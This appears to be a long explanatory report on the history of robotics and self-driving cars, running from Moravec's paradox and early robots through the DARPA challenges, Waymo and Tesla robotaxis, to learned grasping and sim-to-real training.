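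He also tried to quantify the difference. In a 1985 article, *Robots That Rove*, he estimated that vision alone takes a billion nerve cells, a thousand times as many as the cleverest insects have in total. In a later essay, *The Universal Robot*, he rated average computers as a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and far behind them in perception and movement.

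The evolutionary argument is flawed because something that took evolution a long time won't necessarily take engineers a long time. Flight evolved over millions of years, but aircraft crossed the Atlantic 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Moravec expected robots to catch up once computers were powerful enough, and he estimated the whole brain's processing power at about ten trillion operations per second. Graphics cards for home computers passed that figure around 2017, but household robots did not catch up. Either his estimate was much too low or robots mainly lacked something other than processing power.

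Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a more basic objection in January 2026, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He pointed out that nobody has ever tested the paradox empirically, and argued that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Sorting a list of names is easy for both people and computers, so no one writes papers about it. Predicting next year's stock prices is hard for both, and few AI laboratories attempt it. The tasks that remain are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse, which makes the paradox look like a law. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had already called a version of the idea a myth in 1983, before the book appeared.

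Narayanan notes that, as a forecast, the paradox implies that AI will automate scientific research before it automates folding clothes. Progress up to late 2026 fits that order fairly well. Language models write large programs and prove new theorems, while the robots that attempted Benjie Holson's household tasks were still slow and unreliable. However, the paradox has been a poor guide to the two skills Moravec named, perception and mobility. Computer vision improved dramatically after 2012 and a humanoid can now outsprint any human, but manipulation has lagged the most.

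Moravec's paradox described the AI of 1988 well, and it is still a good reason not to judge a robot by how clever its software sounds. It doesn't help much in predicting which physical skill machines will master next. To test it properly, researchers would have to list tasks in advance, have people rate how hard they find each one, and then record when machines managed each task and how much effort that took.

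### Robots without a model of the world

Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, thought the problem was how robots like Shakey were organized. Shakey depended on its model of the room, so if the model was slow or wrong, every later step was too. From 1986 Brooks built robots with no central model.

Brooks built his robots' control programs in layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors. In an early robot, the bottom layer only kept the machine from hitting things, by turning it away when the sonar detected something close. The next layer made it wander by choosing a new direction every so often. A third picked a distant spot and steered the robot toward it. All the layers ran at once. A higher layer could override the signals of a lower one, but if the higher layer failed, the bottom one still kept the robot from driving into a wall. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning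 that a robot can sense its surroundings again instead of remembering them.

The most impressive of these robots was Herbert, which Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built in the late 1980s. Its task was similar to that of the can-fetching machine from 2026: it wandered around the laboratory's offices collecting empty soft-drink cans. One layer looked for can-like shapes with a laser and drove the robot up to them. The arm started reaching whenever the wheels stopped turning, without receiving any message that a can was there, and the hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between its fingers. Herbert kept almost nothing in memory for longer than three seconds. Yet it worked in ordinary cluttered offices, where people moved things about, whereas Shakey had needed painted boxes and plain floors.

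Herbert could not have fetched a full can from a closed refrigerator. It could not have sensed the can from outside, so it would have needed either a memory or a plan. Designers also had to invent each layer by hand and adjust it until it worked with the others, which became harder with every layer they added. The approach worked best for jobs where reacting is enough. For example, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which Brooks's company iRobot launched in 2002, can cover a floor without a record of where it has been.

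### Cars that kept improving

Brooks remembers a 1987 talk in which Ernst Dickmanns, of the German armed forces' university in Munich, showed a self-driving vehicle on a freeway outside the city. The encyclopedia article *Ernst Dickmanns* gives the vehicle's top speed by that year as 96 km/h, nearly five times the ALV's. The comparison favors Dickmanns because a motorway has painted lines and gentle curves, and his early tests took place without traffic.

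But his method was better too. Dickmanns (2015), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, explains that the software kept a running estimate of the road's shape and the car's position on it. From this it predicted where edges such as lane markings should appear in the next picture. It then used the difference between the prediction and the actual picture to correct the estimate. The computer didn't need to store old pictures and could focus its processing on the parts of each new one that mattered. By 1994 the system was tracking lanes 12.5 times a second.

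The money came largely from PROMETHEUS, a European research project with the car industry, so American cuts hardly affected the work. In October 1994 Dickmanns's group and Daimler-Benz took guests onto a three-lane motorway near Paris. Their two cars drove themselves in normal traffic at up to 130 km/h, and each tracked up to five other vehicles. They could change lanes, but only after the safety driver had checked the road and approved the change by setting the indicator. In one recorded manoeuvre, a car had just pulled out to overtake a bus when the bus pulled out as well. The car slowed down, followed the bus, and requested the driver's approval to move over one more lane.

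In November 1995 one of these cars drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It covered more than 1,600 km under computer control, which Dickmanns says was about 95% of the distance on which the team tried it. According to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on Dickmanns's website, the longest stretch without interruption was about 160 km and the top speed was 180 km/h. At that speed the safety driver had to watch for distant obstacles because they were beyond the cameras' range. The system could not handle roadworks, where German crews paint temporary yellow lane lines beside the permanent white ones, because its black-and-white cameras could not distinguish the two colours. The software restarted itself but failed again, so a person had to drive until the roadworks ended.

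In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, developed ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer by imitation. It took in a coarse video image of 30 by 32 pixels and chose one of a few dozen steering directions. While a person drove for a few minutes, the network adjusted itself to match the driver's steering for each image. Good drivers stay in their lane, so the recordings contained no examples of getting back into it. Pomerleau created these examples by shifting each image sideways in the computer and working out how a driver would have corrected the error. Roland reports that the university's second vehicle, an army truck that used neural networks, reached 62 miles per hour on the highway.

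A program called RALPH steered the university's car across America in 1995, though accounts of the drive often credit its predecessor, ALVINN. Pomerleau had scrapped ALVINN and, according to Jalopnik, built RALPH between about January and May of that year. RALPH tried different curvatures for the road ahead, straightened the camera image to match each one, and kept whichever made the lane markings, road edges and even oil stains line up best. It therefore didn't need retraining for each kind of road.

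That July, Pomerleau and Todd Jochem travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or 98% (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, 2015). The share was higher than on the German trip and the trip was almost three times as long, but the task was easier. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* (2025), the two researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, whereas the German car also controlled its own speed. Neither figure measures how often a person had to take over. Both cars carried someone ready to do so at any moment, so the drives are strong evidence of progress in road-following, but not of cars that could do without a driver.

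In 1995, the team predicted that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. Pomerleau thought in 2015 that commercially available autonomous vehicles were "probably five or 10 years" off.

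## Self-driving cars from missed deadlines to working robotaxis, 2004 to 2026

By 1995 a computer could keep a car in its lane for hours while a person sat ready to take over. Removing that person took roughly another 25 years. Driving proved much harder to automate than developers expected, and was then partly solved. It is the best-documented robot task with that history because companies announced their deadlines publicly and regulators made them report what the cars did.

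### The DARPA challenges

In 2000 Congress set a goal of having a third of the military's ground combat vehicles run without a crew by 2015. DARPA, which had cancelled its own self-driving vehicle in 1988, this time offered prize money to anyone whose car could finish a course with nobody on board.

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | 7.3 miles |
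| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, four of them within the 10-hour limit | 6 h 54 min |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 11 | 6 | 4 h 10 min |

Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went the furthest in 2004 before it ran off the edge of a hairpin bend and got stuck. A year and a half later, 22 of the 23 finalists drove further than Sandstorm had.

The 2005 winner was Stanford's Stanley. Its roof-mounted lasers could detect flat ground only up to a little over 20 metres ahead, which was too short a range for driving fast. The software therefore noted the colour, in the camera picture, of ground the lasers had just identified as safe, and looked for the same colour farther away. Stanley kept relearning this colour as it drove, whereas the ALV of the 1980s had relied on one fixed formula for the colour of its road, which failed in shadows.

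The desert races involved hardly any traffic, and in 2005 DARPA gave each team the route as a list of nearly 3,000 GPS points. The 2007 race was closer to ordinary driving. The cars had to obey California traffic law, give way at junctions and park, while sharing the roads with other robots and cars driven by professionals. But there were no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Brooks credits the 2007 race with first making people think self-driving cars might be practical.

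### The deadlines

Google started its own project in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. In 2012, Brooks rode in one of its cars onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office. By 2015, the cars had driven themselves about a million miles with safety drivers on board.

Understanding AI has collected some of the promises that followed. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led the Google project, said in a talk that his eldest son, then 11, could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen." In 2016 Ford announced it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. The same year John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, said that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides "within five years", and that by 2025 owning a car would "go the way of the DVD."

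Ford never mass-produced the car, and Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021. As for Urmson's deadline, Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

Some sceptics underestimated progress. In 2018 Brooks made a set of dated predictions, which he has scored every January since. One was that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo's service in San Francisco comes close enough to make that look too pessimistic. Brooks can still dispute this, because a Waymo recently would not take him to his house and dropped him somewhere else, after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line to customer support.

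### The long tail

In the same 2015 talk, Urmson showed one of Google's cars encountering a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck in circles on an ordinary street. No engineer would have listed that as a case to test. The long tail consists of very many such situations, each rare but together common.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why rare situations delayed the cars so much. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and each turns up once in 10 million miles on average. A car runs into one of them about every 1,000 miles. After a million miles of testing, a fleet has met only about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. If the engineers fix every one of those, the cars will still meet an unfamiliar situation about every 1,100 miles. Ten million miles of testing would increase that distance to only about 2,700 miles.

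A team can spend years solving every problem it finds and see little improvement in how often its cars meet situations they can't handle. Most driving is easy, which helps explain the confident deadlines. A team that had handled 99% of it within a few years could reasonably, but wrongly, think it was nearly done.

The calculation is exaggerated in one respect, because it treats each kind of situation as a separate problem. A car doesn't need a rule about ducks if it slows down for anything that moves unpredictably. How well a system handles unfamiliar situations matters more than the number of situations it has been prepared for, and this also applies to a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

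### How many miles would prove a car safe

Suppose a company thinks that its cars have reached human standards. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND worked out how much driving it would take to show this. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a self-driving car had exactly that rate, the probability of it covering n miles without a death would be

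(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ ≈ e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n)

To be 95% confident that the car is at least as good as people, the company needs a record so clean that a car with the human rate would achieve it only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death during that driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, the company would need about 8.8 billion miles if the true rate were close to the human one, or 400 years with the same hundred cars.

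Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them. Proving safety is arguably even harder than Kalra and Paddock calculated, because engineers keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are only partial evidence about the new one. But injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can show much sooner that its cars injure fewer people. At the injury rate RAND used, 77 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

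### The shakeout

Testing was also dangerous. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. It had not been designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode and relied on the safety driver, who was looking at a phone.

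This was only partly a long-tail failure. A person crossing a road at night is not especially rare, and the investigators criticized Uber's safety management as well as the driver. Uber gave its self-driving division to the startup Aurora in 2020 and made a large investment in Aurora as part of the deal.

Argo AI closed for financial reasons after Ford and Volkswagen, which had put billions of dollars into it, stopped funding it in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off", and Ford moved the money to driver-assistance features that it could sell sooner.

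In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report with federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

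The technology kept improving during these years, even though they looked like a slump to investors. California requires companies to report how often a test car's safety driver has to take over because of a failure or for safety. Google's figure was about once every 1,240 miles in its first report, which ran to late 2015, and Waymo's was about once every 11,150 miles in 2018. The ninefold improvement is only approximate, because the companies had some discretion over what to count and the routes changed, but it is hard to reconcile with stagnation. Companies missed their deadlines because even one takeover every 11,000 miles is far too many for a car without a safety driver.

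### Waymo in late 2026

Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that Waymo operated in 14 cities in September 2026, while Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo doesn't publish detailed fleet figures, but Herger cited Bloomberg's estimates, which add up to at least 3,600 cars. They include more than 1,200 around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver.

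Waymo's robotaxi service is still growing. In October the company removed its waiting lists in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

The best figures on use come from California's utilities regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter. At that rate, the cars in California alone would cover RAND's 275 million miles in about two years.

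But 47.9% of those miles had no passenger in the car, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Empty miles can make a taxi service expensive to run even when the cars drive well. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas. Waymo had also taken its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

#### What made the service work

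Waymo made the problem easier by limiting where its cars drive. A car that drives only in a defined part of Phoenix does not have to handle Norwegian snow or Roman traffic. The company started in Phoenix's suburbs, which have wide, dry streets, and moved to denser and wetter cities as the system improved. Engineers call the places, speeds and weather in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. Because its domain is limited, Waymo counts as Level 4 on SAE's scale and not Level 5, which would mean driving anywhere a person can.

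Waymo's staff first drive around each area and build a detailed map of its lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The car works out its position by comparing what its sensors detect with the map, which also gives the location of traffic lights before the car can see them. The car can also detect when something has changed, but it still has to deal with the change, which the German cars of 1995 could not do when they reached roadworks. Making the map and keeping it up to date adds to the cost of every new city.

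Waymo's newer vehicles carry 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses. Cameras can read signs and colours but struggle in the dark or in glare. Lidar supplies its own light, so a shadow cannot be mistaken for a road, as happened with the ALV. Radar measures how fast things are moving and works better in fog than either. If a camera and a lidar each independently missed one object in a thousand, both would miss the same object only once in a million. The real benefit is smaller because their misses often share a cause, such as heavy rain.

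Finally, a Waymo that can't continue has to stop safely by itself, without waiting for a person to take over. Dickmanns's cars and the minivan that crossed America had no equivalent because they had a person as backup. But an error in the software's assessment of the situation can make stopping dangerous, as when Cruise's car dragged a woman because it was trying to pull over.

#### Help from a distance

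Waymo's remote staff answer queries from the cars, such as whether a road is closed, and can suggest a path. The car still drives itself, so this is remote assistance rather than teleoperation.

Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote team helped its cars in California at 161,824 stops in the third quarter. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. Waymo had more than 2,100 cars in the state, so each car needed help slightly less than once a day. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Cruise's staff had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. The two counts may cover different kinds of events, but the difference is large enough that Waymo's cars were probably far more independent.

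An average doesn't show how bad the worst days are, though. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person, and so many requests came at once that the answers were late. Cars sat blocking junctions until Waymo suspended the service. Each request takes only a minute of someone's time, but when the same event makes a thousand cars send one at once, avoiding delays requires a thousand people or software that doesn't need confirmation.

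#### Are the cars safer than people?

Waymo's own researchers have made the most careful attempt to answer this. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers every mile the cars had driven without a safety driver up to January 2025. The researchers compared the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. They also adjusted the human injury rate upward because police never hear about some minor injuries.

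Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 85% figure is very uncertain because such crashes are rare, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%.

The researchers worked for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check the crash reports in a federal database. A study with the insurer Swiss Re looked at liability claims instead, and over 25.3 million miles it found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. That helps answer the objection that Waymo's result depends on how it adjusted police data. A more serious limitation is that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo is safer than an alert driver in a new car. The 56.7 million miles also exclude freeways.

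California's newer data are consistent with this picture but not conclusive. Hubbard reports that collisions fell from 291 to 201 in the third quarter of 2026. The rate, 6 per million miles, was the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, and no comparable figure exists for human drivers because people seldom report minor scrapes.

The record is still too short to draw conclusions about deaths, as Kalra and Paddock predicted, and it is also hard to interpret. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. By RAND's method, that might count as a death involving a self-driving vehicle, though it provides almost no evidence about the software.

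### Tesla's different bet

Tesla is trying to avoid much of the work that made Waymo slow. Its cars rely on cameras, without lidar or the detailed city maps Waymo uses. Tesla trains a neural network end to end, from camera images to driving commands, mostly on recordings of its customers' driving. Paxton (2026), in *Cybercab Scale-up*, describes this as a bet that Tesla can spread to more cities much faster than Waymo. As evidence that it might work, he notes that Tesla's driver assistance already operates in many countries, and that Wayve, a British company with a similar approach, once drove in 90 cities in 90 days. These examples show that a learned system can cope with a wide range of places, but both involved a person behind the wheel, so they don't show that it can do so without one.

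Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it. In August 2026, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without these employees (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla had said in July that its cars had covered 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 3 September, the unsupervised total had passed a million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

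The growth is fast, but the evidence for the safety claim is weak. RAND's figures put human drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or 0.72 per 380,000 miles. An average driver would have a 49% chance of covering that distance without a reported crash. Tesla's record is therefore consistent with a car that is no safer than a human driver, or one that is much safer. By comparison, Waymo's Californian fleet drives a million miles in under three days.

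If Tesla's cars match Waymo's safety across dozens of cities within a year or two, that would suggest that maps and extra sensors were unnecessary. This would matter for robots generally, because nobody can map every kitchen in advance. So far, only Waymo, which took the slower approach of using maps and extra sensors, has strong evidence of safety at scale.

### Is robot manipulation where driving was in 2015?

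In a blog post that Understanding AI quotes, the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins write that learned manipulation now "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". They also write that "there is a real breakthrough", and robots now fold shirts, which seemed nearly impossible five years ago. Their comparison implies that useful products may still be a long way off.

The history supports their point that a product can come many years after a demonstration. Benjie Holson, who set household tasks that robots partly solved within months, told Scientific American that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. He has shortened his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. Homes also have a long tail of unusual situations, probably a worse one than roads, because they lack the lanes, signs and laws that make strangers behave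 predictably.

Manipulation may also be behind where driving was in another respect. By 2015 most self-driving teams had broadly agreed on a design in which the car builds a map, tracks everything around it, predicts how those things will move, and plans a path. Tesla's bet shows that this agreement wasn't final, but *Why Robotics is a Pre-Paradigm Field* (Tellex and Watkins, 2026) argues that robotics as a whole has no such agreement. Many companies are now betting on VLAs trained on large amounts of data and improved by reinforcement learning. Tellex and Watkins think this might be the right framework, or it might resemble the theory of combustion that stopped Joseph Priestley from understanding the oxygen he had isolated.

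Robohorizon's *The Robotics Bubble Isn't Demos, It's the Deployment Nightmare* (2026) argues that carmakers have a commercial advantage over humanoid makers. People buy cars that can't drive themselves, so a carmaker can sell the vehicle first and improve the software later. A humanoid without intelligence is useless, and there are no existing owners whose robots could be upgraded. This is a fair point about humanoids, but it doesn't apply to the robot arms that factories already own.

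Other differences favour robots. Understanding AI points out that a humanoid's mistake may be less likely to kill someone. A wheeled robot that stops halfway through folding a towel doesn't block a junction, and its owner may not care if it takes ten minutes, whereas a car has to keep up with traffic. (A legged robot is another matter, since it falls over if it loses power.)

Reliability is also far easier to prove when failures do little harm and happen often enough to count. Using the formula that gave RAND 275 million miles, a company could show with 95% confidence that its robot fails at most once in a thousand attempts if the robot completed about 3,000 attempts in a row without failing. At three minutes each, that would take one robot 150 hours. But the result would apply only to the task and conditions tested, and a household robot needs to master hundreds of tasks, while Waymo needed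 to master only driving.

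## Robots that learn, and the projects that closed, 2012 to 2023

In June 2015, DARPA held the finals of a contest for robots that could work in disasters too dangerous for people, like the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011. According to the Pentagon's account, *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks. The robots carried their own power, and the connection to their operators was very poor. The South Korean university KAIST won with its humanoid DRC-HUBO, which finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IEEE Spectrum described the winning run task by task.

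| Task | DRC-HUBO's approximate time |
|---|---|
| Drive a small vehicle around barriers | just over 1 minute |
| Get out of the vehicle | under 4 minutes |
| Open a door and go through | under 2 minutes |
| Turn a valve | 3 minutes |
| Cut a hole in a wall with a drill | 11 minutes |
| Move a plug from one socket to another | 13.5 minutes |
| Get through rubble | under 5 minutes |
| Climb stairs | under 7 minutes |

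The drill and plug tasks, which needed the most precise handling, took more than half the run. DRC-HUBO saved time elsewhere by kneeling and rolling on wheels in its knees.

Defense One's *South Korean team wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2015) reported that two other robots also earned all eight points, and Robohub counted ten teams with more than half the points. But the public mostly saw videos of robots falling over. On the first day, people had to hoist fallen robots back up with a gantry, except for Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, which had tracks as well as legs and got up by itself. Popular Science ran an article titled *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*.

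*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own explanations. Operators on each of the top six teams made a serious error, often because they were hurrying. The robots kept their own balance and planned their own steps, but people usually had to point out where the valve or the drill was. Behaviours that had worked in rehearsal also failed because of small differences. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and another team's robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by four centimetres.

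No robot held the stair rail or put a hand on a wall to steady itself. Extra support makes climbing easier for a person, but every new contact changes the equations a robot's controller has to solve, so most teams programmed their robots to touch as little as possible. Atkeson's team got the best reliability by moving its robot slowly and freezing it whenever the software predicted a fall. The robot scored 14 of 16 points over two days without a fall or a physical rescue, as Atkeson, Babu and colleagues reported in *No Falls, No Resets*.

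### From photographs to grasping

By then many researchers thought they knew how to replace fragile hand-written behaviours. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs named the objects in photographs. The network had five guesses per photograph and missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next best entry. It learned its visual features from 1.2 million labelled photographs, whereas earlier programs had relied on features that people designed, such as particular patterns of edges. By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors on this test than a person who had practised it.

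Researchers had good reason to expect the same in robotics. Poor vision had held robots back since Shakey, and engineers were still designing robot behaviours by hand, as they had once designed visual features. If a network could learn to name what was in an image, it could perhaps also learn how a robot should move in response to one. In 2015 DeepMind published a network that learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen.

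The difficulty was getting data. The photographs were already on the web, and people only had to label them. But no comparable collection of robot movements existed, so Google set out to make one.

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2016) describes what people came to call the arm farm. Over two months, between 6 and 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins. After each attempt, the system checked whether the gripper had caught anything, so nobody had to label the results. A network then learned to estimate the probability that a given movement, followed by closing the gripper, would succeed.

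To use the network, the robot's software drew 64 possible movements at random, kept the six with the highest estimates, and drew another 64 similar to those. After three rounds, it chose the best movement. It repeated this procedure two to five times a second, so the arm could correct itself if an object rolled away. On objects it had not seen in training, the system succeeded about four times in five.

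Two years later, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, raised that to 96%. They used seven robots and more than 580,000 grasps, which took several weeks to collect. Their network estimated a quantity called Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training pushed each estimate toward

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The robot earned 1 for holding an object up at the end of an attempt and lost 0.05 for each step before that.

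The formula lets a robot learn moves that are useful only as preparation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an object is wedged against the side of the bin. Grabbing it at once works 60% of the time, so Q is 0.6. Pushing it into the open first incurs a penalty of 0.05 but raises the chance of a successful grab to 95%, so with γ close to 1, Q is about 0.9 and the robot pushes. Kalashnikov and colleagues' robots learned to push objects into better positions, and to try again after a bad grip, without anyone programming them to.

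*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that training only on data from earlier experiments gave a grasp success rate of 86%. Adding 28,000 grasps that the robots made while the network was still learning raised the rate to 96%, probably because the new attempts exposed the current policy's mistakes.

This was strong evidence that a network could learn to grasp unfamiliar objects. But picking up any object from a bin is a single skill, and it is easier than fetching the object someone asked for. If every household skill needed half a million attempts, collecting them all on real robots would be too expensive for any company.

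### Practice in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, without damaging any hardware. Engineers first describe the robot and its surroundings to a physics program, including the shape and mass of each part, how the joints move, and how slippery the surfaces are. The program then advances time in steps of a few thousandths of a second. At each step it calculates the forces, then the accelerations, then the new positions.

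Reinforcement learning then trains the policy in this simulated world, often for the equivalent of many years. Finally, the engineers copy the policy onto a real robot.

A policy trained in simulation often fails on a real robot. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap. It arises because the simulator is always somewhat wrong, and reinforcement learning will exploit any error that increases reward. If simulated fingers grip better than real ones, the policy learns to rely on a grip that the real robot doesn't have.

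Domain randomization addresses this by training the policy in many versions of the simulator, each inaccurate in a different way. The software picks new values for friction, mass and other properties before each practice run, and training maximizes the average reward across the runs. If the range of values is wide enough, the real world resembles one more variation of the simulator.

Suppose a robot holds a 90-gram cube between two fingertips. Each finger pushes with force N, and friction can hold up at most μN per finger, where μ measures how rough the contact is. The cube stays up if 2μN is at least its weight of 0.88 newtons. If μ is always 0.5 in the simulator, a push of 1 newton per finger is enough, and the policy may learn to use just that. A real cube with μ = 0.3 would fall, because holding it takes 1.47 newtons per finger. A policy trained with every value from 0.3 to 0.7 would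 learn to squeeze harder, but a grip that is safe for a slippery cube may crush a raspberry.

Randomizing appearance works the same way. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), a team at OpenAI trained a network on computer-drawn images to judge a cube's orientation. Without varied lighting, colours and camera positions, the network's error was 4° on drawn images but 129° on real ones, which made it useless on real images. With that variation, the error was 6.5° on drawn images and 7.8° on real ones.

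### The Rubik's Cube hand

The same team trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube using only simulated practice. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of turns, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

Akkaya and colleagues also automated the choice of how much to vary the simulation. Training began in a single simulated world that matched measurements of the real hand. The software regularly set one property, such as gravity, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² (9.8 on Earth) and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

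The policy had a memory, so it could adjust to how the cube behaved while handling it, instead of relying on one compromise for every environment. In simulation, it took about 1.6 seconds longer to turn the whole cube over the first time than it did later. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down again.

The real hand succeeded in six of ten trials on an easy scramble that needed 15 quarter-turns. On a full scramble, which needed 26, it succeeded twice. Sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. When the hand had to rely on cameras for that as well, it managed two of ten easy scrambles and no full ones. The hand also operated inside a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips, so the result was far from showing that a robot could pick up and solve a cube in an ordinary living room.

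The full scramble required 43 successful movements in a row, including those that turned the whole cube over. The hand finished 20% of the time. If each movement succeeded independently with probability p, then p⁴³ = 0.2, so p was about 96%. To finish 90% of the time, the hand would have needed a success rate of almost 99.8% per movement.

A simpler test with a solid block measured the gap between simulation and reality more directly. The hand had to turn the block to one target position after another, up to 50, without dropping it. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges of simulated variation averaged 42.5 targets in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. Widening the ranges automatically, with the same training time, raised the real average to 13.3, and much longer training raised it to 32. But when the team retested its policy from an earlier project, that policy's average fell from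 18.8 to 4. The team suspected that its changes to the hardware and the simulator had caused the drop.

### Why walking transferred better than handling

Four-legged robots crossed the same gap with less trouble. ANYmal, a robot about the size of a large dog, came from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Its researchers found that their simulator modelled the legs well but the motors badly, because real motors respond with delays that are hard to model. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues recorded how the real motors behaved, trained a small network to imitate them, and put it into the simulator. The resulting policies ran on the real robot without further training. ANYmal beat its previous speed record by 25% and learned to get up after a fall, which no two-legged robot had managed at the DARPA contest.

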